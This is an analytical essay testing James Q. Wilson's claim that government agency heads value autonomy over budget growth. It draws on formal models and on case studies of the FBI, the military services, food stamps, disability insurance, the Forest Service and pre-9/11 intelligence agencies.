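The experiment is good evidence that people will guard a project to get credit, even when this costs the pair most of its earnings. But the model predicted a turf war in only one of the twelve combinations, and the prize had to make up almost all of the reward before anyone behaved that way. Nobody knows whether favourable publicity makes up 95% of what an agency head cares about, or 50%. Herrera and colleagues calculate that turf wars would occur under a wider range of conditions if the prize were fixed, but they didn't run that experiment. Their participants also couldn't bargain or build trust with a regular partner,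 as the heads of real agencies sometimes can. Nor could anyone order the participants to share, whereas Congress can at least try to make agencies do so.

### Mission and culture

Neither model includes anything like a sense of mission. In Ting's, the value an agency places on one task doesn't depend on its other tasks, so a new task can draw money away from an old one but can't make the staff care less about the old one. In the turf war model, an agency's productivity is fixed. A modeller could represent an unfamiliar task by raising its cost or lowering the agency's productivity at it. But without a way to measure beforehand how well the task fits the agency, the modeller could choose whatever number made the agency refuse it, and Ting's objection to Wilson would apply to the model as well.

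*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) includes missions in a model of officials who work hard for the sake of their careers. It finds that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders aren't sure which missions it is pursuing. Agencies with several missions therefore receive less autonomy. This supports Wilson, because an executive who wanted autonomy would have a reason to turn down a second mission even if his staff were happy to take it on. The paper also finds that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission, much as Ellison argued about the foresters. But the officials in the model are looking after their careers, whereas Wilson had in mind people who believe in the work.

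These models also use a narrower concept of autonomy than Wilson's books do. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon (2009) observe that formal theorists have mostly equated autonomy with discretion over policy, while historical studies use a richer and more political definition. Wilson's 1989 definition covered both rivals and political superiors. Ting's model includes only the superior and the turf war model only the rival, and no actor in either model wants autonomy for its own sake.

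So some of what Wilson took for a desire for autonomy could have been a desire for credit. An executive who wants public credit and one who wants to protect his staff's shared idea of their work may both refuse to share a task with another agency. If Congress gave both agencies full credit for a joint success, the first executive would probably agree to share, while the second would still refuse.

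## What would count as evidence for or against the claim?

Almost anything an agency does can look like a search for autonomy. A follower of Wilson can say that an agency's head took on a new task to keep rivals out, or refused it to avoid sharing control. Under Wilson's rules, executives should fight for some work and avoid other work, so anyone who already knows an agency's decision can probably find a rule to explain it.

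The growth theorists' claim is easier to test than Wilson's. John Conybeare, discussing Niskanen's budget model, writes that no quantitative theory of bureaucracy since 1966 had appeared both testable and widely applicable. Niskanen's original model is wrong about any agency head who turns down a larger budget. Wilson's claim also has to rule something out before any case can support it.

### Judging the offer before the decision

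Wilson's claim can be tested if researchers judge, before they know what the agency did, whether a task fits the agency's core mission and whether the agency would have sole control of it. Wilson and the growth theorists both expect an agency to accept a funded task that fits well and that no other agency would share. If the task fits badly or would be shared, the growth theorists still expect the agency to accept it, while Wilson expects the agency's head to refuse, to press for sole control, or to accept and then neglect the work.

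It would count against Wilson's claim if an agency head eagerly took on a funded task that suited the agency poorly and involved strong rivals, and then staffed it properly. It would also count against the claim if an agency, without pressure, gave up well-funded work that its staff liked and that no other agency was doing.

Researchers should judge fit from evidence that existed before the offer, such as the professions of the staff, the kinds of work that earned promotion and how front-line workers described their job. An agency's later statements are much less useful, as the Army Corps's claim to the Kings River project showed. Exclusivity is easier to judge because researchers can usually count the agencies with legal authority over the subject.

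Ting complained that people recognise a sense of mission only in hindsight, after seeing how well an agency coped with a task. But to test Wilson's claim about refusals, we only need to know whether the staff saw the task as their kind of work when it arrived, and somebody could have asked them then. If the staff disagreed among themselves, the claim makes no clear prediction, and the case shouldn't count for or against it.

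*Turf wars in government administration* (Finke, 2020) tests rival predictions of this kind on the European Commission's policy proposals. One is that departments will cooperate efficiently if their managers care about good policy, and the other is that they will waste resources if their managers are competing for turf.

Even a careful study may miss some refusals. Legislators who expect an agency to resist a task may assign it to another agency without asking the first, and an agency head can privately discourage an offer. Published refusals are therefore likely to come from unusually controversial cases.

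### Ellison's signs of autonomy

Ellison distinguishes three kinds of autonomy. An agency's legal autonomy is the authority its founding statutes give it to make decisions. Its political autonomy comes from legislators' support and public agreement with its work. Its fiscal autonomy is its control over its revenue and spending.

When any of these comes under threat, Ellison looks for three behaviours. First, an agency may avoid control by elected officials, acting to stop outsiders from changing its legal, political or fiscal position. Ellison notes that officials could tighten their hold on the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power by making its board elected, abolishing its separate water fund or putting it under state utility regulators. A department that campaigned against such changes would be showing this behaviour. Second, an agency may resist predation by other agencies, refusing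 to share its programmes or give them up. Third, it may avoid unwanted functions, which are new tasks that could hinder its critical tasks.

Avoiding unwanted functions is the only one of these behaviours that clearly separates Wilson's account from Downs's, in which officials also dislike accountability and defend their programmes. It is also the easiest to misuse, because the explanation is circular if the only sign that an agency didn't want a function is that it avoided it. Researchers can avoid this by using Ellison's definition and asking beforehand whether a task would take staff and attention away from the critical tasks.

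These behaviours show an agency defending its autonomy. But an agency that has no rivals and that Congress leaves alone can have a great deal of autonomy without showing any of them, because it has nothing to resist.

### Other meanings and a fuller scheme

Many researchers use "autonomy" to mean something other than undisputed jurisdiction. In *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Bersch and Fukuyama (2023) use it to mean the degree of discretion that political superiors should grant officials. *Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Separation of Powers* examines how much discretion officials think they have. Either kind of discretion could be wide or narrow regardless of how many rivals an agency has, so evidence about discretion bears on only part of Wilson's claim.

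In *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* (first drafted in 2009), Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon sort research on the subject into three traditions. Formal theorists usually measure autonomy by the range of policies an agency can adopt without its superiors overturning them. Historians, above all Daniel Carpenter, study how agencies build reputations and alliances that let them change what politicians want. A third group, which mostly studies European governments, divides autonomy into types, such as control over staffing, secure revenue and freedom from later interference.

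Caughey and colleagues combine these traditions by defining an autonomous agency as one that forms its goals independently and can carry them out. Forming goals independently requires differentiation and coherence, and carrying them out requires resources and freedom from three kinds of outside constraint. All of these conditions are necessary, although autonomy is a matter of degree.

| Part | What it requires | What researchers could measure |
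|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | the agency forms its goals by a process that could lead it to disagree with outsiders | qualified staff, powers to investigate, variety of information sources |
| Coherence | staff recognise and endorse one set of goals | surveys about mission, length of careers, share of political appointees |
| Sufficient resources | the agency has the means to act | budget, share of budget requests granted, skilled staff, breadth of legal mandate |
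| No veto | outsiders can't stop it from acting | what the law permits or forbids, results of open clashes with politicians |
| No reversal | outsiders can't undo what it has done | decisions that courts or others overturn, number of agencies with overlapping missions |
| No punishment | outsiders can't make it suffer for acting | strength of allied interest groups, reputation, value of the services it provides |

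Carpenter counts an agency as autonomous only if it wants something different from what politicians want. Caughey and colleagues require only that it could have come to want something different. They point out that, under Carpenter's definition, an agency would lose its autonomy if it persuaded Congress to share its views.

The scheme includes most of what Wilson meant by autonomy. Coherence resembles his sense of mission, and the number of agencies with overlapping missions is a fair measure of rivals. But the whole scheme is unsuitable for testing his claim, because it treats a larger budget and a broader mandate as sources of autonomy. An agency head who accepted every task for the money would then gain autonomy as well as size, so no decision could distinguish Wilson's claim from that of the growth theorists. A test of his claim has to leave out resources and measure changes in the other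 five parts.

The scheme also conflicts with Ellison's view that new overseers reduce an agency's autonomy. Caughey and colleagues expect an agency with several political superiors to be safer from reversal, because the superiors must agree on a different policy before they can overrule it. Both could be right, since five committees may never agree to overturn an agency's decision, but each can summon the agency's director to a hearing. Researchers should therefore record separately how often overseers reverse an agency and how much of its time they take.

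The scheme is also limited because it measures how much autonomy an agency has, while Wilson's claim is about how much its head wants. If researchers measured an agency before and after it took on a task, they would learn how much autonomy it lost. To learn whether its head minded, they would have to look at what he gave up to avoid the task.

### Other explanations of a refusal

An agency may refuse a task because it lacks the legal authority to do it. To distinguish this from a desire for autonomy, researchers should look at how the agency responds to proposals to change the law. An agency that wants the task will support the change and may have asked for it, while one that is guarding its autonomy will lobby against it or stay silent. If the law is vague, researchers can check whether the agency interprets it generously for work it likes and narrowly for work it dislikes. If so, the agency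 is probably using the law as an excuse.

An agency may also refuse a task because it lacks money or expertise. If money is the only obstacle, the agency should accept once Congress covers the full cost, and it will often have asked for the money in earlier budget requests. Expertise is harder to separate from autonomy, because a task that requires new kinds of staff usually also fits badly with the agency's existing work. An agency that lacks experts but wants the task will try to recruit them. The evidence for Wilson is much stronger when an agency already has the experts but refuses a task it would have to share.

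Sometimes an agency avoids a task because the president or Congress told it to. Researchers have often tested for political control by checking whether an agency's policy changes after control of Congress or the presidency changes. A refusal that ends under a new president was probably the previous president's choice, while one that lasts under presidents with different aims more likely came from the agency. But Caughey and colleagues warn that an agency that always obeys may look the same as one that nobody can control, because superiors never punish or overrule either. They also note, following Carpenter, that an agency may have shaped politicians' preferences. The agency's head may have asked for the order to avoid a task, so researchers need letters, drafts or testimony showing who first proposed it.

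Fear for reputation is the hardest explanation to rule out, and it was part of Hoover's reason for keeping the FBI out of narcotics work. An executive who cares only about reputation should refuse a scandal-prone task even if his agency would hold it alone, but should willingly share a safe one that brings good publicity. One who wants autonomy should hesitate even over the safe task if sharing it would give a rival a say in his agency's work. Busuioc's *Friend or Foe?* uses both turf and reputation to explain why national authorities cooperated smoothly with the EU's border agency but not with its police agency.

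Reputation may also be a means to autonomy, as Wilson held in 1978. An executive who protects his agency's reputation for the sake of autonomy may make the same decisions as one who hates bad publicity. Private papers might show his motive, but a record of the tasks he accepted and refused often won't.

### Five questions to ask of any case

1. Before the agency responded, did its staff regard the task as their kind of work, and how many other agencies had authority over it?
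2. Did the agency have the legal authority to do the work, or could it have obtained that authority by asking?
3. Did the agency turn down, or try to get rid of, a task that came with enough money and time to hire staff, but that fitted badly or that it would have had to share?
4. Did the agency respond in the same way under presidents and congressional leaders who wanted different things?
5. Did its response depend on whether it would hold the task alone, even when the risk of scandal was the same?

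The question about a funded offer is the most telling, because a head who wants autonomy should respond differently from one who wants size. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that heads who put autonomy first refuse 70% of funded offers that both fit badly and require sharing, and heads who put size first refuse 20%, mostly because of legal limits, political orders or fear of scandal. A refusal then multiplies the odds that a head puts autonomy first by 3.5. If researchers look only at cases where none of these other reasons applied, the rates might be 65% and 5%. A refusal would then multiply those odds by 13, and an acceptance would multiply the odds that the head puts size first by 2.7.

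If the task had instead suited the staff and belonged to the agency alone, both kinds of agency head might accept it 95% of the time. An acceptance would then not change the odds, no matter how hard the agency had lobbied for the work.

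## Do Wilson's own cases support the claim?

In Wilson's best-known cases, the FBI avoided investigating drugs and organised crime, the Army gave up its air arm, the Agriculture Department was willing to lose food stamps, and the Social Security Administration had trouble with disability insurance. The FBI case has by far the most evidence, partly because some of the bureau's internal papers on drug enforcement are now public.

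### The FBI under Hoover

Until 1965, the Treasury Department ran almost all federal drug enforcement. According to a 1977 FBI feasibility study, reorganisations moved much of this work to the Justice Department in 1968 and combined several drug agencies into the DEA in 1973. The FBI is also part of the Justice Department, so either reorganisation could have given it drug work and many more agents. According to *FBI-DEA Task Forces* (1982), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, people in 1973 envisaged a larger drug role for the FBI, but nobody defined it. Hoover, who ran the bureau from 1924 until his death in 1972, had kept it out of drug enforcement.

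Drug work suited Hoover's agents badly. Kirkus Reviews' *The Investigators*, a review of Wilson's 1978 book, contrasts FBI agents, who investigated crimes after the fact, with drug agents, who often instigated drug purchases themselves. In davekasten's account of Wilson's 1989 book, the FBI also saw no way to "solve" drug trafficking as it could a kidnapping. And the Treasury's Bureau of Narcotics had been doing the work since 1930. Growth theorists would still expect Hoover to want the extra agents, so his refusal to take on drug work supports Wilson's claim. But the support is weak, because a director who only feared bribery scandals would also have refused.

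Organised crime helps to separate these motives, because Hoover neglected it even though no other federal agency controlled the whole subject. In 1951, about 30 million Americans watched televised Senate hearings on gangsters, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A 1957 Meeting Forced the FBI to Recognize the Mafia* recounts that he still refused to acknowledge an American Mafia. Six years later, state troopers discovered more than 60 underworld bosses meeting at Apalachin, New York. Time's *The Fight Over the Future of the FBI* points out that the FBI had neither expected nor detected the meeting. Robert Kennedy, who became attorney general in 1961, learned that the bureau had a dozen agents working against organised crime and more than 1,000 on political security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kennedys and Hoover*. In a 1963 statement, the Justice Department admitted that the federal government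 had only scraps of evidence until 1960.

Hoover's defenders often say that the FBI lacked the legal authority to do more. A forum contributor on the American Mafia history website calls this baseless, because gangsters committed plenty of crimes that the bureau could already investigate, such as kidnapping, hijacking and bank robbery. A forum post is weak evidence, and Congress did widen the bureau's powers in 1961, but a dozen agents is very few even for the powers it had before then.

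Rival agencies don't explain Hoover's reluctance here, and Wilson advises executives to look for work that nobody else does. Fear for the bureau's reputation explains both refusals better. It also explains why Hoover changed course once Apalachin and Kennedy had made neglecting the Mafia embarrassing. *1966*, on the American Mafia history website, shows that by that year he was telling Congress about his agents' achievements against the Mafia when he presented his budget request. Wilson could accept this explanation, since he saw prestige as a means to autonomy.

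Neither refusal kept the FBI small. It had about 8,500 agents when Hoover died, according to Time. This counts against the view that an agency must accept every task to grow. But someone who thinks agencies prize size could reply that Hoover turned down work only because Congress was already giving him agents for other things.

### The FBI after Hoover

In 1977, Attorney General Griffin Bell asked the FBI to study whether it should take over the DEA's work. The FBI had 8,333 agents and the DEA had 2,016, so a full merger would have made the FBI about a quarter larger. The study team, all FBI officials, favoured the idea only if the FBI kept its own management and methods, the DEA ceased to exist as a separate body, and any job losses fell on DEA staff. Under their terms, the FBI would take the criminal investigations but leave border control, foreign crop eradication and the regulation of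 legal drug makers to other agencies.

Clarence Kelley, the FBI director, went further in a letter to Bell, suggesting that a single border agency could take over most of the foreign drug work and the interception of smugglers. The FBI would then need relatively few of the DEA's people. This letter is better evidence for Wilson's claim than anything Hoover did, because Kelley was prepared to take jurisdiction over domestic drug crime and let most of the staff go elsewhere. However, he was answering a question from his superior rather than making his own bid. The study also raised the possibility that some DEA staff were corrupt, so fear of scandal may still have influenced him.

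Bell accepted a DEA proposal for joint task forces with the FBI. Twenty-one agents from each agency began working together in September 1977 in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York to catch organised criminals who dealt in drugs. The two sides soon quarrelled. An FBI memorandum from New York complained that the DEA promoted agents for making arrests and seizing drugs, which left them with little patience for long investigations. FBI supervisors in all three cities told GAO that the DEA had chosen impossible targets so that the task forces would fail. One supervisor said that drug agents had pursued his main target without success for nearly 30 years. GAO's auditors couldn't check these claims against the case files because the FBI wouldn't let them see any.

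The Justice Department ended the programme in 1979, but the Los Angeles task force carried on because it was producing cases. Its supervisor thought it had done better because its agents had more freedom to follow leads and choose their own targets. So agencies with clashing methods shared work successfully in at least one office.

In January 1982, the attorney general gave the FBI jurisdiction over drug crime alongside the DEA. Giuliani (1982) explained in *Testimony of Rudolph Giuliani on March 29, 1982 Concerning Coordination* that the head of the DEA would now report through the FBI's director. The DEA's head, Francis Mullen, was a career FBI agent who had taken charge in July 1981 (DEA, *1980*). For *Examination of the 1982 Decision to Reorganize the FBI and the DEA*, Colwell (1985) interviewed people involved in the change and concluded that policymakers had considered resistance to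 it but had not seen that resistance as a serious obstacle.

By June 1989, the FBI had 1,566 of its 9,606 agents, or 16%, on drug cases, according to GAO's *Coordination Between DEA and the FBI* (1990). Wilson would expect an agency to neglect such work, which was both unfamiliar and shared with a strong rival. But since Hoover's time, President Reagan had made drugs a priority, so neglecting drug cases would have been risky. The bureau had also found a version of the task that suited it. Its agents treated a trafficking ring like any other criminal organisation, and it measured success by the number of organisations they dismantled.

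The FBI was less good at sharing. The DEA's head never did report through the FBI's director, and the two agencies set their priorities separately. FBI field offices regularly used the DEA's intelligence files, but the FBI gave the DEA no access to its own. A joint committee took on 56 projects to bring the agencies together, and officials told GAO that nine had succeeded. The DEA held back too. The FBI said it had provided seven people for a joint intelligence unit, while the DEA had assigned no full-time staff.

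The attorney general rejected a merger in 1987, but FBI officials still told GAO that theirs was the logical choice if there was to be a single drug agency. Wilson would expect an executive who shares a task to press for sole control of it. Downs would expect the same, because sole control would probably have brought the FBI much of the DEA's budget. Other agencies suspected the FBI of wanting more. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Law Enforcement Bastions Slowly Settle Turf Wars* (1994) reports that when the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, got the job of settling disputes among the Justice Department's investigative agencies in 1993, some officials at those agencies likened him to a fox guarding chickens. The FBI's attachment to drug work had limits, however. After 2001 it cut about 550 positions from its drug programme, by far its largest such reduction, according to GAO's *FBI Transformation*.

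### The Army, the Air Force and Key West

The Army gave up far more than the FBI ever refused. In 1947, the National Security Act made the Army's air arm a separate service, taking away about 300,000 people, close to a third of the Army's strength. The Army's leaders, including its chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, supported the change. Many airmen believed that bombing an enemy's cities and industry would win wars, while ground commanders mainly wanted aircraft to help their troops.

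The Army's willingness to give up its air forces fits Wilson's claim, but it could also have other explanations. President Truman wanted a separate air force. The airmen had also run most of their own affairs since 1942, so the Army was giving up people it hardly controlled. And some Army leaders expected the unified defence establishment created by the same law to protect them from the Navy in budget disputes, so the Army could have agreed to the split out of concern for its budget.

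In March 1948, James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, met the service chiefs at Key West, Florida, to divide the work among the services. Broadly, the Army got war on land, the Navy got war at sea and kept its aircraft carriers, and the Air Force got long-range bombing and air defense. The executives Wilson describes would want an agreement like this because each service would have fewer rivals. But executives who cared only about budgets might want it too, for the same reason that competing companies sometimes agree to divide a market.

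The services' treatment of work they disliked is more revealing. The Army depended on the Air Force to move its troops by air and on the Navy to move them by sea. Ting notes that the Air Force neglected airlift and the Navy neglected sealift, although both tasks resembled their other work and could have justified bigger budgets. The services couldn't refuse these tasks, so they kept them and did them badly. A service that wanted to grow should have asked Congress for large fleets of transports. The best alternative explanation is that money was limited and the commanders thought bombers and warships mattered more. That is hard to separate from a sense of mission, since people who believe in their main work will think it deserves the money.

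In a further trade in 1966, the Army gave the Air Force its larger transport aeroplanes, and the Air Force dropped its claim to most helicopters. The Army lost aircraft but no longer had to argue over the helicopters it cared about most.

Such agreements didn't end the disputes. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Pentagon’s Constant War--for Turf* describes a project Admiral Thor Hansen worked on for the secretary of defense, which could have had Air Force bombers laying mines in sea lanes. The Navy let him know it disapproved. The Air Force would have supplied the bombers, so the Navy was turning down help with its own work. It may have feared that funding would later move to the Air Force along with the mission, which is the explanation Downs would give.

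### Food stamps

The food stamp case looks the most striking, but davekasten gives no year for his claim that the programme made up two thirds of the Agriculture Department's budget. In fiscal 1980, food stamps cost about $9 billion and the department spent about $35 billion, so the share was roughly a quarter, though that would still be a lot to give away. The two-thirds figure may include school lunches and other food aid, and come from a year when farm payments were low.

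The natural recipient of the programme was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which handled cash welfare. It was hardly a rival, because the Agriculture Department was the only federal department running food stamps. Wilson's conditions conflict here, since Agriculture had sole federal control but the work didn't suit it and brought in a new constituency. Its willingness to lose the programme suggests that sole control matters little to an agency when the task is a poor fit.

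It also matters who in the department was willing. A separate Food and Nutrition Service ran the programme, and its staff could hardly have seen food aid as a distraction from their real work. In *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, Golden (2000) titles her chapter on this service under President Reagan "Limited Opportunity, Limited Resistance". Reagan cut food stamps, and staff should have fought him whether they wanted growth or loved the programme. The title suggests that they put up little resistance, though perhaps only because they had few chances.

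The department kept food stamps, and the money that came with the program, whether or not its leaders wanted it. Farm-state members of Congress needed city members' votes to pass crop subsidies, and food stamps gave city members a reason to support farm bills.

Two rival explanations remain possible: the programme provided very little slack, and the secretary of agriculture may have been following a president who wanted all welfare programmes in one place. The food stamps case therefore illustrates Wilson's claim well but is weak evidence for it.

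### Disability insurance

Congress added disability insurance to Social Security in 1956, and by 1980 the programme was paying out about $15 billion a year. The Social Security Administration had to share the work with state agencies, which assessed applicants on its behalf, but the states could not take the programme away from it.

davekasten, following page 100 of Wilson's book, describes missed deadlines, collapsing morale and constant conflict with Congress. Staff who had enjoyed sending cheques to pensioners now had to decide who was really disabled, and they hated it. Some of this trouble probably came from a different programme, Supplemental Security Income, which pays poor people who are old or disabled and which the agency took over from the states in 1974. Either way, the agency accepted the work and struggled with it.

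The agency's leaders had wanted disability insurance and had campaigned for it for years, against opposition from doctors and insurance companies. They saw it as the next step in protecting workers who lost their income, but clerks in the local offices found it an unpleasant new kind of case. Wilson's 1978 claim was about executives, and these executives sought a large new task, as Downs would have expected.

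Wilson could reply that the leaders misjudged how well the task would fit. That may well be true, but then the case can't show that executives turn down tasks that fit badly. It is better evidence for his view of what such a task does to the staff, though the trouble may have come from the work itself rather than its poor fit with the agency. A new agency with no other mission might have had just as much trouble, because deciding who is too ill to work is difficult and the people turned down are bound to complain. In the early 1980s, after Congress had ordered more frequent reviews, the Social Security Administration told several hundred thousand people that their benefits would stop, and many courts and state governments rebelled.

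### How Wilson chose his cases

Wilson chose these cases because they illustrated his argument, and he doesn't report how many new tasks agencies accepted without complaint. Ting notes that Congress established 246 agencies between 1924 and 1973 and also gave countless new tasks to existing ones, which accepted some of them happily. As an invented example, suppose existing agencies received 2,000 new tasks in those years and resisted 40. Wilson could have filled several chapters with those 40 cases, even though they made up only 2% of the total.

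Wilson's way of finding cases probably made refusals look more common than they were. According to a review published by FEE, a free-market foundation, he took the examples in *Bureaucracy* from other sources. Journalists and historians are more likely to write about an agency that turns down money, because that is surprising, than about one that accepts it and does roughly what Congress asked.

In the early 1970s, Wilson was a consultant to the DEA and an informal adviser to FBI Director Clarence Kelley, and *The Investigators* grew partly out of this work, according to the Contemporary Thinkers entry on the book. He knew both agencies unusually well, but he also heard their managers' explanations, and a manager who has avoided a task would probably rather cite the agency's mission than admit he feared scandal.

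Wilson's hand-picked cases can still refute the claim that every agency head wants the largest possible staff, since Kelley suggested sending most of the DEA's people elsewhere. But more hand-picked refusals would not show that autonomy is the dominant motive, or even that executives usually put it ahead of size. To test that, someone would have to list offers to expand first and then find out how the agencies responded.

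### The Forest Service

Ting bases his Forest Service counterexample on Herbert Kaufman's 1960 book about the service's rangers. A single ranger might sell timber, fight fires, issue grazing permits and look after campers. If dissimilar tasks generally destroyed an agency's sense of mission, the Forest Service should have lost its own by 1960.

Wilson's best reply is that the rangers regarded all of this as forestry. They also did most of it without competition, because the service was in charge of an area of land, not just one function. Anyone who wanted to graze sheep or cut down trees in a national forest had to ask the Forest Service.

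The service's early history supports this reply. In 1905, its chief, Gifford Pinchot, persuaded members of the House to transfer the nation's forest reserves from the Interior Department to the Agriculture Department, where he worked. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, recounts that Pinchot wanted to charge users and restrict grazing, and that he defeated the Speaker, Joseph Cannon, to get his way. Pinchot was expanding, but into work that foresters wanted to do, and he took that work from another department instead of sharing it.

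Kaufman's book describes how rangers thought in about 1960, so it could help test the reply. A researcher could use it to predict which of the service's later duties, such as protecting endangered species, rangers would see as foreign to their work, and then check whether they neglected those duties more than the rest.

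## What have later studies of agencies found?

Hoover's record in the Second World War shows one agency head responding to the same task under different conditions, which Wilson's cases rarely do. From 1940 to 1946, the FBI ran the first foreign intelligence service in American history. Hoover spent much of the first two years trying to give it away, and later asked to extend it worldwide.

### Hoover's foreign intelligence service

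Most historians had treated the service as one more thing Hoover grabbed. In *The FBI and Foreign Intelligence*, Webb checked this view against the service's administrative files in the National Archives, which include Hoover's private exchanges with his deputies.

The FBI got the job of covert work abroad partly because it had no good excuse for refusing. In the spring of 1940, the heads of the FBI and of Army and Navy intelligence agreed that somebody should do this work. The Army and Navy feared that spying would endanger their attachés' diplomatic status, so they were happy for the FBI to do it. A committee of the three agencies and the State Department proposed a separate service. President Roosevelt rejected that plan in a telephone call and assigned the FBI to the Western Hemisphere, where it would work at the State Department's request.

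Hoover fought hard when the head of Army intelligence tried to narrow this assignment. But in March 1941 he recommended that Army or Navy intelligence take the service over, and by April he had stopped expanding it. When the Navy asked that summer to enlarge its own secret operations in Mexico, Hoover had his deputy, Edward Tamm, offer it the entire country, but the head of naval intelligence declined. In December, Hoover told the attorney general that he would gladly hand everything to William Donovan, who was building a rival intelligence organisation. He again offered to withdraw in September 1942, after the Army had set up its own undercover network in Latin America. In Guatemala, an Army attaché had tried to recruit a man who already worked for the FBI, then recruited the man's brother.

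Webb concludes that Hoover wanted either all the authority over a task or none of it. Hoover's reason, given in the December memorandum, was that if two agencies ran operations in one country and something went wrong, each could blame the other.

Hoover's 1941 offers were probably sincere, because he said the same things in private to his deputy, Tamm, whom he had no reason to bluff. In July 1941 he agreed with Tamm that giving up Mexico would free at least half a dozen agents and might help the bureau "get rid of most of the work". He later told Tamm to get the Navy's commitment in writing. The offers could still have been a bluff, since Hoover ended up with firmer authority after making them. Roosevelt signed a directive confirming the FBI's role in January 1942, and the Army and Navy signed an agreement dividing up the work that October. The 1942 offer, made in a letter to the head of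 Army intelligence, may have been partly a bargaining move.

Hoover's 1941 offers to give up the FBI's intelligence service in Latin America support Wilson better than his refusal of narcotics work does, because he already had the agents, the money and the president's backing. However, he made the offers even while the FBI was the only agency authorised to do secret work in the region. Sole control was evidently not enough for him when his agents had no experience of the task and a mistake could cause a diplomatic scandal.

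By October 1942, the service had 156 agents in Latin America, and it later located 24 secret enemy radio stations. Hoover's attitude changed as the service succeeded. In December 1944 he proposed a worldwide service under the FBI, and in August 1945 he urged the plan on a new attorney general. Webb thinks Hoover wanted more power by the time he made this proposal, and that other historians dated this desire too early.

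Blain (2021), in *No Gestapo*, gives three connected reasons why the proposal failed: President Truman opposed it, the war had produced many competing agencies, and decision-makers dreaded an "American gestapo". The study's sources include State Department records and the papers of Truman's budget director. In January 1946, Truman created the Central Intelligence Group, a forerunner of the CIA, which also took over the FBI's work in Latin America.

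Hoover's proposal refutes the idea that agencies want only to carry on with what they already do, but not Wilson's claim, because most of the conditions that had made Hoover reluctant in 1941 had changed. His agents had learned the work, and much of it was catching spies, which is fairly close to ordinary detective work. He proposed to leave military and naval intelligence to the armed services, so the FBI would have had the rest of the field to itself. Doing nothing was also dangerous, because Donovan had a plan of his own and whoever won would probably absorb the FBI's existing service.

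But a director who only wanted a bigger FBI would have made the same proposal, so it isn't evidence for Wilson either. The events of 1941 are more useful for choosing between the two theories. A growth theorist has to say that Hoover tried to give away a funded service because he feared the bureau would lose even more after a failure. That is possible, but it is already close to Wilson's view.

The case also suggests that how well a task fits an agency can change. An agency that performs unfamiliar work for several years will hire people for it, learn how to succeed at it and perhaps start to regard it as its own. Wilson's rule about avoiding tasks far from an agency's main work may therefore predict the agency's first response much better than its behavior five years later.

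### The FBI and the CIA before September 2001

Political superiors often ask an agency to change the balance of its existing work, which is harder to refuse than a new task. The political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) studied a request of this kind in *Spying Blind*, which asks why American intelligence agencies adapted so slowly to terrorism after the Cold War. She interviewed 75 current and former officials, catalogued the recommendations of a dozen unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001, and traced the agencies' opportunities to disrupt the attacks of 11 September 2001. By her count, the CIA missed 11 and the FBI missed 12.

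One of them concerned Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000, the CIA watched him attend a meeting in Malaysia of al Qaeda, the group behind the attacks. It learned his full name and that he held a visa for repeated visits to the United States. It did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001, by which time he had spent months in the country. CIA officers had not routinely put al Qaeda members on the list and had no formal training in doing so. One employee told congressional investigators that adding names to the list was "not incumbent" even on the agency's special bin Laden unit.

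The FBI formally made terrorism its top priority in 1998. On September 11, 2001, 6% of its staff were working on counterterrorism, and new agents got more time for holidays than for counterterrorism training. A few weeks earlier, all 56 of its field offices had failed an internal review of their counterterrorism work. One official told Zegart that the prevailing attitude at the bureau was "real men don't type", and that a real agent needed only a notebook, a pen and a gun.

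This strongly supports Wilson's view that leaders struggle to change a critical task from above, but it is much weaker evidence of what the leaders wanted. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, wrote in December 1998 that the agency was at war with bin Laden and should spare no people or money. He then tried to greatly enlarge its Counterterrorist Center but failed, and on the day of the attacks the center had five analysts assigned to bin Laden. If Tenet meant what he wrote, the resistance came from below him.

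The FBI also didn't object to the extra posts. *How Security Agencies Control Change* (Roberts 2009) shows that the number of its intelligence officers, whose job was to piece together scattered information, rose from 224 in fiscal 1992 to 1,027 in fiscal 2000. Zegart reports that an assessment found the vast majority of the bureau's intelligence analysts unqualified for their jobs. So the bureau seems to have left its main work as it was while accepting growth, as Downs would have predicted, and neglecting intelligence work, as Wilson would have predicted.

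### Counting reforms

Among these later studies, Zegart's catalogue comes closest to the list of offers that Wilson never compiled. The dozen studies it covers made more than 500 recommendations, 340 of them about the intelligence agencies. Before the attacks, the government fully implemented 35 of the 340, or about 10%. It took no action on 268, or 79%, and presumably implemented the other 37 in part.

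A commission's recommendation usually comes with no money, so an agency that ignores it has not necessarily turned down anything of value. Some recommendations also needed a decision by Congress or the president, who may have been the ones who did nothing. The 79% therefore shouldn't be read as a refusal rate. A better test would sort the 340 recommendations by what the agencies would have had to give up. If Wilson is right, proposals that required an agency to share information or accept a stronger coordinator should have failed more often than proposals that gave it new staff for work it already did. If both kinds failed equally often, indifference in Washington would be the more likely explanation. Zegart instead sorts the recommendations by subject and by the organisational problems they identified.

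She also had no clear success to compare with the failures. She first planned to study how well different foreign policy agencies had adapted to the end of the Cold War, but the officials and experts she consulted told her that none had done particularly well. She then chose an event that was known to be a disaster. Anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find missed warnings, and without an agency that adapted quickly, it is hard to know which features of the slow ones mattered.

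Several of Zegart's explanations don't involve autonomy. In a later chapter, *Implementing Change* (2011), she argues that even businesses adapt badly and that public agencies have further handicaps. An agency that fails to change is rarely shut down. Its political opponents often help design it and add rules that make it work badly. Its managers, as Wilson had shown, have little freedom to move people and money, and its leaders leave quickly. After 2001, CIA directors served an average of two years, and eight people held the FBI's top counterterrorism post for about a year each. An agency with these problems would change slowly even if everyone in it welcomed the new task.

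Short tenures also raise a problem for Wilson that Zegart doesn't discuss. Autonomy takes years to build and brings benefits over decades, so an executive who expects to leave in two years has little reason to give up money for it. Hoover, who ran the FBI for 48 years, had much more reason to do so. Wilson's claim may fit long-serving directors and senior career staff better than it fits the political appointees who run most departments.

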